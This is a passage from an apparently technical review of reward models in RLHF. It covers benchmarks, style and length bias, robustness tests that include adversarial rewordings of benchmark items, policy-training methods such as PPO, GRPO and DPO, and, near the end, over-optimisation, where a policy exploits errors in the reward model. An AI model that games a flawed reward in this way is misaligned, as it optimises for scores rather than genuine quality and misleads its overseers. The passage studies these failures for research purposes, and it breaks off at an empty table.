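| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 41.9 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | 77.6 | 69.9 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 96.4 | 88.1 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 98.4 | 90.3 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 1,865 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 79.5 |

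The averages combine very different scores. INF-ORM is almost perfect on safety but usually fails to pick the reply that obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". The average also weights every domain equally, although the instruction-following score of 66.3 comes from only 160 prompts and has a margin of error of about seven points.

*Skill-RM* (2026) shows that the top overall score had changed little by June 2026. Its method, an AI judge built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2, against 84.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. On RM-Bench, the Skywork model scored slightly higher, with 92.8 against 91.5. The largest gains are on JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness in difficult problems. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that GPT-4o and leading reward models score only about 64% on it. A larger version of Skill-RM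 reached 85.2, but it did worse than the smaller version on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, even when the papers name the same benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain because it doesn't fit a test in which a judge picks one reply. *R-Align* (2026) reports 87.9 on RewardBench 2 for Qwen3-14B, which would beat every model in the table, but it describes the test as pairwise. If each comparison contained only two replies, guessing would score 50% rather than 25%.

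### Length and style

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem using three replies about Schrödinger's cat. A correct reply, saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the reply wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong reply raised its score to 4.66. The reward model therefore predicts that people would prefer the longer wrong reply to the correct one 54.5% of the time.

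The same thing happened across the benchmark. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in the 2024 tests, scored 89.0% when style favoured the right reply, 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where style favoured the wrong reply. On the hard comparisons in maths and code, it scored only 28.4% and 30.7%, which is worse than guessing. Its safety average was 95.7%, but safety was an easier test. For harmful requests, the right reply was a refusal from GPT-4o and the wrong one came from an uncensored model, so the two were very different.

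A reward model can also have the opposite bias and favour plainer replies. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct appears to do this, since it scored 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones. Its average of 64.8% looks ordinary, so the bias shows only in the breakdown by style.

Newer models are less affected by style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces RM-Bench scores for the second Skywork series, in which the 8-billion-parameter version based on Qwen3 gets 91.9%, 85.7% and 70.1% on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. The gap of about 22 points between easy and hard is roughly half that of the 2024 model. The paper also tests a debiasing method on a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6%, but easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, and the average rose by only 1.7 points. One would expect easy accuracy to fall if the model had been relying on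 style to get some of those comparisons right.

Length is a poor guide to correctness. PPE includes a simple baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which picks the longer of two answers. It chose the correct answer in only 46% of the correctness pairs and 31% of the programming pairs.

### Rewording the same test

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which reply is better. Some changes were mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text or a space around every punctuation mark. Others imitated ordinary noise, including typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, and translation into Spanish and back. A third group targeted particular subjects, for example by adding the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of wrong code.

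All ten models tested, seven reward models that output scores and three AI judges, were brittle regardless of size, and in many cases accuracy fell below 50%. Swapping the two maths answer formats cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%, which shows how much some models had depended on the LaTeX box. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so rewording changed the models' ranking as well as their accuracy.

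Not all of these failures are equally worrying. A booking agent's users will make typing errors, but few will add misleading comments to code. Automatic paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, although Wu and colleagues found them reasonable in small manual checks. However, a policy in training can learn to produce unusual text if the reward model scores it highly.

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model more stable. They fitted it to ratings and added a penalty for scoring a reply y differently from its paraphrase ỹ:

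(r(x, y) − s)<sup>2</sup> + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))<sup>2</sup>,

where s is the human rating and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy before and after the rewrites.

| Section of RewardBench | Standard, original | Standard, rewritten | With penalty, original | With penalty, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
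| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original items but raised it on the rewritten ones, except in safety. It also helped with changes very unlike paraphrases. Adding paraphrases as ordinary training data, without the penalty, helped less.

The more stable reward model also chose better replies. The replies it picked from sets of 64, and those written by a language model trained on such picks, won up to 59% of comparisons against replies obtained the same way with the standard reward model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged these comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so a human evaluation would be more convincing.

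### Moving to new domains, languages and policies

The reWordBench experiments also test transfer between domains. The training data, HelpSteer2, consists mainly of open-ended conversations and has no dedicated coding or arithmetic section, yet the standard model got 86.6% on RewardBench's reasoning section. Its accuracy there fell to 65.9% after the rewrites, the largest drop of the four sections, so some of the apparent transfer probably came from features such as answer format.

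RM-Bench gives another comparison. It tested four reward models of the same design, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different source.

| Training data | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless dialogue) | 60.1 |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 56.9 |
| Nectar (replies from many models) | 54.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 52.2 |

The source made a difference of eight points, about as much as in Pukdee and colleagues' comparison of four datasets. Even the best of these models scored only ten points above guessing.

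Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models to separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model. Data from the Skywork collection helped most with safety and staying on topic, while the Tülu collection was better for factuality. Combining them gave a higher average than either alone for every starting model they tried. In maths, the starting model mattered much more than the preference data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Preference data seems to shape which qualities a reward model scores highly, but it can't easily make up for weak maths ability in the starting model.

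They also found that a second pass over the data sometimes helped, although the usual advice is to stop after one. Eight of their eighteen best models had trained for two passes.

There is less evidence on languages other than English. PPE's votes cover more than 121 languages, but 55% of the votes are for English prompts, so a reward model can score well overall and still perform poorly in a less common language. It can also score well overall and perform poorly for some users. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how 24 model configurations generalise across diverse preferences and reports best-of-n accuracy and ranking consistency as well as pairwise accuracy.

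The standard benchmarks don't test long conversations much either. RM-Bench prompts average between 13 and 141 tokens, depending on the domain, and the longest type of reply averages about 720. A reward model could do well on RM-Bench and still miss that a booking agent failed in its fifth turn to use what the user had said in the first.

Newer or stronger policies cause a further problem, because their replies may contain fewer of the obvious mistakes that the reward model learned from. On PPE's votes between strong chat models, the best dedicated reward model, Athene-RM-70B, was right 66.6% of the time. Noisy votes explain some of the errors, but it got only 69% on the correctness pairs, whose labels come from automatic checks. Each of those pairs came from a single language model, so the right and wrong answers could look very similar. Testing one fixed reward model on successive generations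 of a policy would measure the effect of newer policies more directly, but PPE doesn't do this.

Some studies vary the form of the reward model while testing these shifts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench to test both Bradley-Terry models and models that choose directly between two replies. Liu and colleagues compare scoring models with language models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the policy's probabilities, relative to those of its starting model, can serve as rewards. The DPO models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher on RM-Bench than scoring models trained on the same data, but both methods learn from pairs. None of these studies trains the same network with a pairwise loss and a listwise loss and then tests both on new domains or wordings, so they don't show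 whether a listwise loss transfers better.

### Does a better score give a better policy?

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends largely on how developers use the model. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models on sets of 16 replies from one language model and kept the highest-scoring reply each time. The reward models' average results across seven tests of maths, code, knowledge and instruction following had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The benchmark closely matches this use, since in both cases the reward model has to pick a good reply from a fixed set.

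The link was much weaker when the team used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised that average to about 60. Past a modest level of accuracy, a better benchmark score made little difference.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results when used to train a Tülu policy with PPO, because they came from a different model family than the policy. Performance fell significantly when the reward model was built on Llama Instruct or trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO. A benchmark that tests every reward model on the same fixed replies can't detect this mismatch.

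Frick and colleagues tested reward models by having people judge the language models trained with them. Nine leading reward models each scored 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers turned each reward model's scores into preference pairs, used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set, and put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. On the site's Elo-like scale, the original Llama model scored 1178 and the best trained version scored 1216. Four of the nine scored below the original, by margins well within the error. The lowest-scoring version was trained using a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

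Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these results best, and the researchers report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. The correlation for RewardBench was negative. ArmoRM finished fifth of the nine models, although *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that it topped the RewardBench leaderboard when it came out. But with only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so one was more likely to do well by chance.

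A reward model's score in its weakest domain predicted the votes better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. That explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to look at the lowest domain score before the average.

Other studies also find that the choice of benchmark matters:

- Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench and results after PPO, against 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither is statistically significant, and the data come from only four reward models.
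- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while scores on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares the ranking of reward models on its benchmark with their ranking after PPO. The rank correlation is 0.37, higher than for two earlier personalised benchmarks but still weak. The reported values fit a comparison of just six reward models.
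- *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests what a reward model's internal representations encode about six kinds of preference, and reports a strong correlation with the quality of the trained language models.

In each of these papers, the new benchmark is good at predicting outcomes that its own developers chose. The results can still be right, since a test of cultural knowledge ought to predict cultural performance better than a general test does. But the correlations may not hold for a different goal, such as booking hotels.

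Similar accuracy can even lead to opposite results. In *R-Align*, two AI judges with comparable scores on three benchmarks were each used to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's average score across general knowledge, science, code and instruction following collapsed. Such a collapse would be less likely to appear in Malik and colleagues' results, because they reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run rather than the last. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a milder case, in which training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making replies longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *Nemotron-Cascade* also concludes that a higher RewardBench score doesn't necessarily lead to a better chat model.

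*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) explains why accuracy can miss such differences. Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but some errors affect training more than others. If the hotel agent almost never replies in verse, a wrong score for verse has almost no effect. It also usually doesn't matter whether a bad reply scores slightly too high or too low, as long as its score stays below the policy's current average, because training makes it less likely either way.

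Some errors in a reward model can help training. Suppose the agent often lists three suitable hotels without offering to book, and only rarely completes the booking. If the list earns a fairly good reward, training can make it more common and take a very long time to shift to completing the booking. A reward model that scores the list too low avoids this. Shang and colleagues prove these results for a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. They then adjust ranking accuracy to reflect how harmful each error would be. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the adjusted measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

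The studies therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model will choose among replies from a fixed model, and developers can use it to rule out poor reward models before training a policy. It is much less useful for choosing between good reward models, because the policy's starting point and the size of the score gaps also matter, including how widely scores vary across the policy's own replies. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of the top reward model on the leaderboard and train their own version from the same model family as their policy, rather than download the top model itself.

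## Training a policy with the learned reward

Best-of-n uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while most reinforcement learning methods also depend on the gaps between them.

### Picking and imitating good replies

Best-of-n leaves the policy itself unchanged:

1. Sample n replies to the request from the policy.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the reply with the highest score.

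Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score, so doubling every score or adding ten to all of them doesn't change the choice. If a hotel agent offers the right guesthouse in one reply out of five, the chance that at least one reply contains it is 59% with four samples and 97% with sixteen. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. The drawback is that the policy must write n replies for every answer. Developers can avoid doing this for every user by fine-tuning the policy on the winning replies, a method called rejection sampling.

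Reward-weighted imitation needs no new replies, which makes it suitable for offline training. The policy learns to predict recorded replies, as in instruction tuning, but some replies count more than others. The loss is

L = −Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> log π(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>),

where π(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) is the policy's probability of the recorded reply and the weight w<sub>i</sub> depends on its reward.

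The simplest weight is the reward itself, so a reply with a reward of 2 counts twice as much as one with a reward of 1. This requires a meaningful zero, which neither pairwise nor listwise losses provide. Adding 10 to both rewards changes the ratio from 2:1 to 12:11, which makes training almost the same as ordinary imitation. Negative rewards cause a worse problem, because the loss keeps falling as the reply's probability approaches zero.

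Weighting each recorded reply by e<sup>r/β</sup>, where r is its score and β is a positive constant, keeps the weights positive. Raising all the scores for one prompt by the same amount doesn't change the relative weights of its replies, but it gives that prompt more influence unless developers normalise the weights within each prompt. A small β concentrates training on the highest-scoring recorded replies.

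### Learning from new replies

REINFORCE, the simplest of the standard reinforcement learning methods, trains the policy on replies it has just written:

1. Sample a reply y to a prompt x.
2. Subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward for that prompt, from the reply's reward. The result is the advantage.
3. Adjust the policy's parameters along (r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x), which makes the reply more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

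Suppose the policy writes the guesthouse and city-centre replies equally often, and their scores are 1.8 and −0.4. Using the average score, 0.7, as the baseline gives advantages of +1.1 and −1.1. Without a baseline, adding ten to both scores would give 11.8 and 9.6, and every update would make whichever reply the policy had just written more probable. The updates would still favour the guesthouse on average, but with far more noise. With a baseline, only the difference between the scores matters, and doubling it doubles the size of the update. A common variant, RLOO, samples several replies to a prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each reply's baseline.

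Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, reuses each batch of replies for several updates. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch and trained on two million replies. Reuse is risky because the policy gradually moves away from the version that generated the replies. PPO therefore limits how much the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one can contribute to the objective. With a typical limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes no further gradient once it has become 20% more probable. PPO also usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from an unfinished reply as a baseline.

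In RLHF, the reward that PPO raises normally includes a KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)],

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, usually the policy before this stage of training. If the policy writes a reply four times as often as the reference model does, the penalty is 1.39β, or 0.14 when β is 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the output varied and close to the text on which the reward model was reliable. It also kept story continuations coherent, since their labellers had been asked only about style. Runs with the same β could drift by quite different amounts, so in some experiments they adjusted β automatically, by at most 2% at a time, to keep the drift near a target.

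Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a group of replies to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and, in its original form, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Both sets therefore carry the same weight in training, even if the small differences are only errors in the reward model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later variant that removes normalisation terms because they bias training.

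| Method | What it uses from the reward |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The order of the sampled replies |
| Imitation weighted by r | Ratios, which require a meaningful zero |
| Imitation weighted by e<sup>r/β</sup> | Differences, measured against β |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Differences, whose scale affects the step size |
| PPO with a KL penalty | Differences, measured against β |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | The relative sizes of the gaps within a group |

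REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO use only the reward's value. The Gumbel-softmax method, which is used to train some dialogue agents that make bookings, also passes the reward model's gradient back into the policy.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the average penalised reward is

J(π) = Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) r(y) − β Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log [π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y)].

The policy that maximises J multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward over β:

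π*(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z, where Z = Σ<sub>y</sub> π<sub>ref</sub>(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why π* is the best policy, take the logarithm of its definition and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

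J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = π*.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two replies, with rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better reply with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%. With β = 0.1, the probability is e<sup>10</sup> / (e<sup>10</sup> + 1), or over 99.99%. These probabilities also depend on the reference model. If it gives the better reply only 1% of the time, the optimal policy gives that reply 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1.

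Adding a constant k to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by e<sup>k/β</sup>, so the policy stays the same. This holds even if k differs between prompts, so the arbitrary constants left by pairwise and listwise losses do not affect the policy. Doubling every reward changes the policy in the same way as halving β, because 2r/β = r/(β/2).

A reward model that exaggerates the gaps between replies therefore weakens the KL penalty. With β = 0.5, a gap of 2.2 between the two hotel replies multiplies the odds of the better one by about 81. If further training of the reward model widens the gap to 3.3, the factor rises to about 735, although the ranking stays the same. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) reports this problem. The researchers kept versions of their reward model after one, two and three passes over the data because PPO was so sensitive to the choice.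 When the reward model overfitted or became overconfident, the penalty stopped working, and PPO tended to collapse into repeating high-reward tokens.

The reference model in the formula gives fluent text an advantage over nonsense. Replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output (an entropy bonus) gives an optimum proportional to e<sup>r/α</sup>, where α is the strength of the bonus, so any such advantage must come from the reward model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared the KL penalty with the entropy bonus on summarisation, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty was stable, the runs with an entropy bonus quickly over-optimised. Lower rates helped the smallest and largest models but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, so the differences between model sizes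 could be chance.

### Skipping the separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same optimum to train a policy directly on preference pairs. Their method, DPO, starts from the expression for the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) cancels in that difference. Writing s(y) for β log [π(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)], the loss for a chosen reply y<sub>c</sub> and a rejected reply y<sub>r</sub> is

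L = −log σ(s(y<sub>c</sub>) − s(y<sub>r</sub>)).

This is the usual reward-model loss with s as the score, so the policy is also an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, as long as the reference model gives every reply a nonzero probability.

As in reward-model training, pairs in the wrong order get the largest weight. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the chosen reply's probability and halved the rejected one's. The implicit gap is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, so the predicted preference is only 53%. A 90% preference requires a gap of 2.2, so the ratio between the two replies' probabilities has to change by a factor of e<sup>22</sup>. If each reply has 50 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the chosen reply by about 25% and lower that of each token in the rejected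 reply by about 20%.

The loss depends only on how the chosen reply's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so it doesn't guarantee that the chosen reply becomes more probable. Halving the chosen reply's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth gives the same loss as doubling the chosen reply's probability and halving the rejected one's. In the first case, the lost probability goes to replies that nobody compared.

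DPO also has a form for whole rankings. For K replies numbered from best to worst, the Plackett-Luce version is

L = −log ∏<sub>k=1</sub><sup>K</sup> e<sup>s(y<sub>k</sub>)</sup> / Σ<sub>j=k</sub><sup>K</sup> e<sup>s(y<sub>j</sub>)</sup>,

which is ListMLE applied to the implicit rewards. Z(x) cancels here as well. Rafailov and colleagues derived this version but did not test it. In their experiment on film reviews, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and split each set into six pairs.

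### Listwise losses for the policy

In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison between pairwise and listwise losses. They sampled eight replies to each prompt from a 770-million-parameter policy. An 11-billion-parameter model compared every pair, and each reply was labelled with its average chance of winning. They then trained the policy on the same lists with different losses. Pairwise DPO used every pair from each list, so it learned from as many ranked replies as the listwise losses did.

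Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, is pairwise DPO with a weight for each pair. The weight is larger when the two labels are further apart and when swapping the replies would change the top of the policy's current ranking:

Δ<sub>ij</sub> = |2<sup>ψ<sub>i</sub></sup> − 2<sup>ψ<sub>j</sub></sup>| · |1/log(1 + τ<sub>i</sub>) − 1/log(1 + τ<sub>j</sub>)|,

where ψ is a reply's label and τ its current rank. For three replies with labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, already in the right order, the best-worst pair gets about nine times the weight of the pair formed by the second and third replies. The top two replies get nearly four times its weight. Pair-splitting would treat all three pairs equally.

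The table shows how often a PaLM 2 judge preferred the trained policy's output to the dataset's reference answer. The 95% margins of error are about one point.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ListNet (softmax) | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise DPO | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Training on whole rankings with a Plackett-Luce loss worked no better than splitting them into pairs, as in most of Katkuri and colleagues' robot experiments. LiPO-λ did better, but it also used the numerical labels, which both DPO losses ignore, so its lead doesn't come from the list structure alone. ListNet also used the labels and did far worse, so using them is not enough. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ beat pairwise DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

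Human raters also chose among the outputs of the three strongest methods. For summaries, they preferred LiPO-λ 40% of the time, pairwise DPO 19% and Plackett-Luce DPO 16%, with no clear preference in the rest. For dialogue, the figures were closer, at 27%, 20% and 20%. Liu and colleagues also ran a test using lists of three replies that people had ranked, without any scores from a model. LiPO-λ again came first, with 27.1% against 25.5% for pairwise DPO, a difference of two or three prompts out of 155.

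### DPO against reinforcement learning

Many comparisons between DPO and reinforcement learning change several things at once. *DDO-RM* (2026) argues that a fair test of methods that use a reward model should give each method the same reward model, prompts and budget for generating replies. The original DPO learns from recorded human choices and has no separate reward model. It also trains on replies collected beforehand, while PPO and GRPO generate new ones during training.

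Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the effect of the loss separately from the effect of how recently the replies were generated. Every method started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score replies to user prompts. GRPO used each reply's score minus the group average. DPO used only the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt and ignored the size of the gap between their scores. The offline version generated all replies before training, and the others generated new ones after every ten updates, every five or every one. GPT-4o judged the results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests.

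| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new replies every 10 updates | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new replies every 5 updates | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new replies every update | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Training on newly generated replies mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Fully online DPO beat offline DPO by 22 points on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Online DPO and GRPO differed by about five points or less, and each scored higher on one benchmark. With an older GPT-4 judge, online DPO scored higher on both. The pattern was similar in mathematics, where a program checked the answers. On the Math500 test, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO and to between 57.2% and 58.9% with the other methods.

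These results suggest that using score gaps gave GRPO no consistent advantage over DPO, which trained on pairs of the best and worst responses. However, the experiment covers only one starting model and one reward model for open-ended requests, and Lanchantin and colleagues also used that reward model to select checkpoints.

Human judgements of new replies can also improve the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during PPO and retrained the reward model on them. Labellers preferred the resulting Reddit summaries 71% of the time to those from a policy whose reward model used only early data. The extra comparisons made little difference when the task was to continue stories in a given style.

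Earlier comparisons used fixed preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites one study in which PPO performed best after careful tuning and another in which better preference data improved results by 8%, compared with 2.5% from switching from DPO to PPO. The review recommends PPO when the recorded preferences cover too few kinds of reply, although it takes four to eight times the training compute. By default, it recommends SimPO, which resembles DPO but scores replies by average log-probability per token, adds a margin and needs no reference model.

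The differences between direct methods are often small. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports a win rate of 25.15% on AlpacaEval 2 for its own method, CPO, against 24.60% for DPO. This half-point gap is well within the sampling error of a benchmark with about 800 prompts, and far smaller than the effect of new replies in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment.

### Accurate rewards and slow training

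A reward model can rank every reply correctly and give the policy very little to learn from. Suppose it scores the guesthouse reply 0.51, the city-centre reply 0.49 and a page of gibberish −5. The order is right, but the policy never writes gibberish, and the scores of the two replies it does write differ by only 0.02, so their advantages in REINFORCE would be +0.01 and −0.01.

Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of the scores across replies sampled from the policy. They prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as the learned one, but it assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

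In their main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and supplied all the preference labels. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. All the rewards were on a common scale.

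| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version was perfectly accurate, but it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward. Across the five trained reward models and the squeezed version, the improvement in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. The second correlation is negative partly because the comparison deliberately included a perfectly accurate but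 nearly flat reward, so it isn't evidence that accuracy is harmful.

High variance isn't sufficient either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it increased its scores the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly. The best reward model also changed from one policy to another, because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical replies and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues found that an average of variance and accuracy predicted early improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

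Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would increase their variance, but it would also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. It would not change the size of the score gaps among common replies relative to the gaps between common and rare ones. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group, as the original GRPO does, makes the advantages larger when typical replies have similar scores, but it enlarges the reward model's errors by the same factor.

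### One reward at the end or one per turn

In a booking dialogue, developers also have to decide when the agent receives its reward. The simplest choice is a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct booking and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE then gives every turn the same advantage, so training makes a helpful question less likely if the dialogue failed and a pointless one more likely if it succeeded.

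These errors average out, but only over many dialogues. Suppose the agent asks about parking in half of its dialogues, and the booking succeeds 80% of the time when it asks and 40% when it doesn't. The baseline is the overall success rate, 60%. Asking then has an average advantage of +0.2, but each dialogue in which the agent asks gives either +0.4 or −0.6. The average reaches twice its standard error after about 16 such dialogues. The greeting at the start of each dialogue gets updates of a similar size, but they average to zero.

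A critic can reduce this noise without changing the reward. If it correctly predicts a 60% chance of success before the question and 80% after it, the turn gets an advantage of +0.2 straight away. In general, the advantage of turn t is

A<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + V(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − V(s<sub>t</sub>),

where r<sub>t</sub> is any reward for the turn itself and V is the predicted future reward from a given state of the conversation. An inaccurate critic assigns credit to the wrong turns. GRPO has no critic and normally gives every token in a sampled reply the same advantage. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind PPO's reuse of old samples relies on step-by-step advantages and so doesn't carry over to GRPO. They therefore generated new replies for every GRPO update.

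The other option is a learned reward for each turn, which can give feedback on the parking question as soon as the agent asks it. Training still has to count later rewards, or a question that earns nothing itself but makes the booking possible gets no credit. Methods usually add up the rewards from the current turn onwards, since a turn can't affect what came before it. Some also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, a successful booking three turns after the question counts for 0.73 instead of 1.

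Turn rewards also create more opportunities for error. If the reward model gives 0.2 for every question because successful agents tend to ask questions, five unnecessary questions earn as much as a correct booking. A final reward based on the database avoids this error, but the agent may need many more dialogues to learn which turns mattered, and offline training can't generate them. If offline training weights every turn by the dialogue's final result, the policy also imitates the useless turns in successful dialogues. A reasonably accurate reward for each turn lets the policy learn from good turns even when the dialogue failed.

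## When the policy exploits errors in the reward

A reward model is trained only on comparisons of replies that some policy has already written. As training changes the policy's replies, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its data, and some of its scores will be too high. Training makes overrated replies more common and underrated ones rarer, so the errors don't cancel out. This over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

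### How one overrated reply takes over

Suppose the hotel agent gives four kinds of reply, and someone knows their true quality.

| Reply | Share of the starting policy's replies | True quality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
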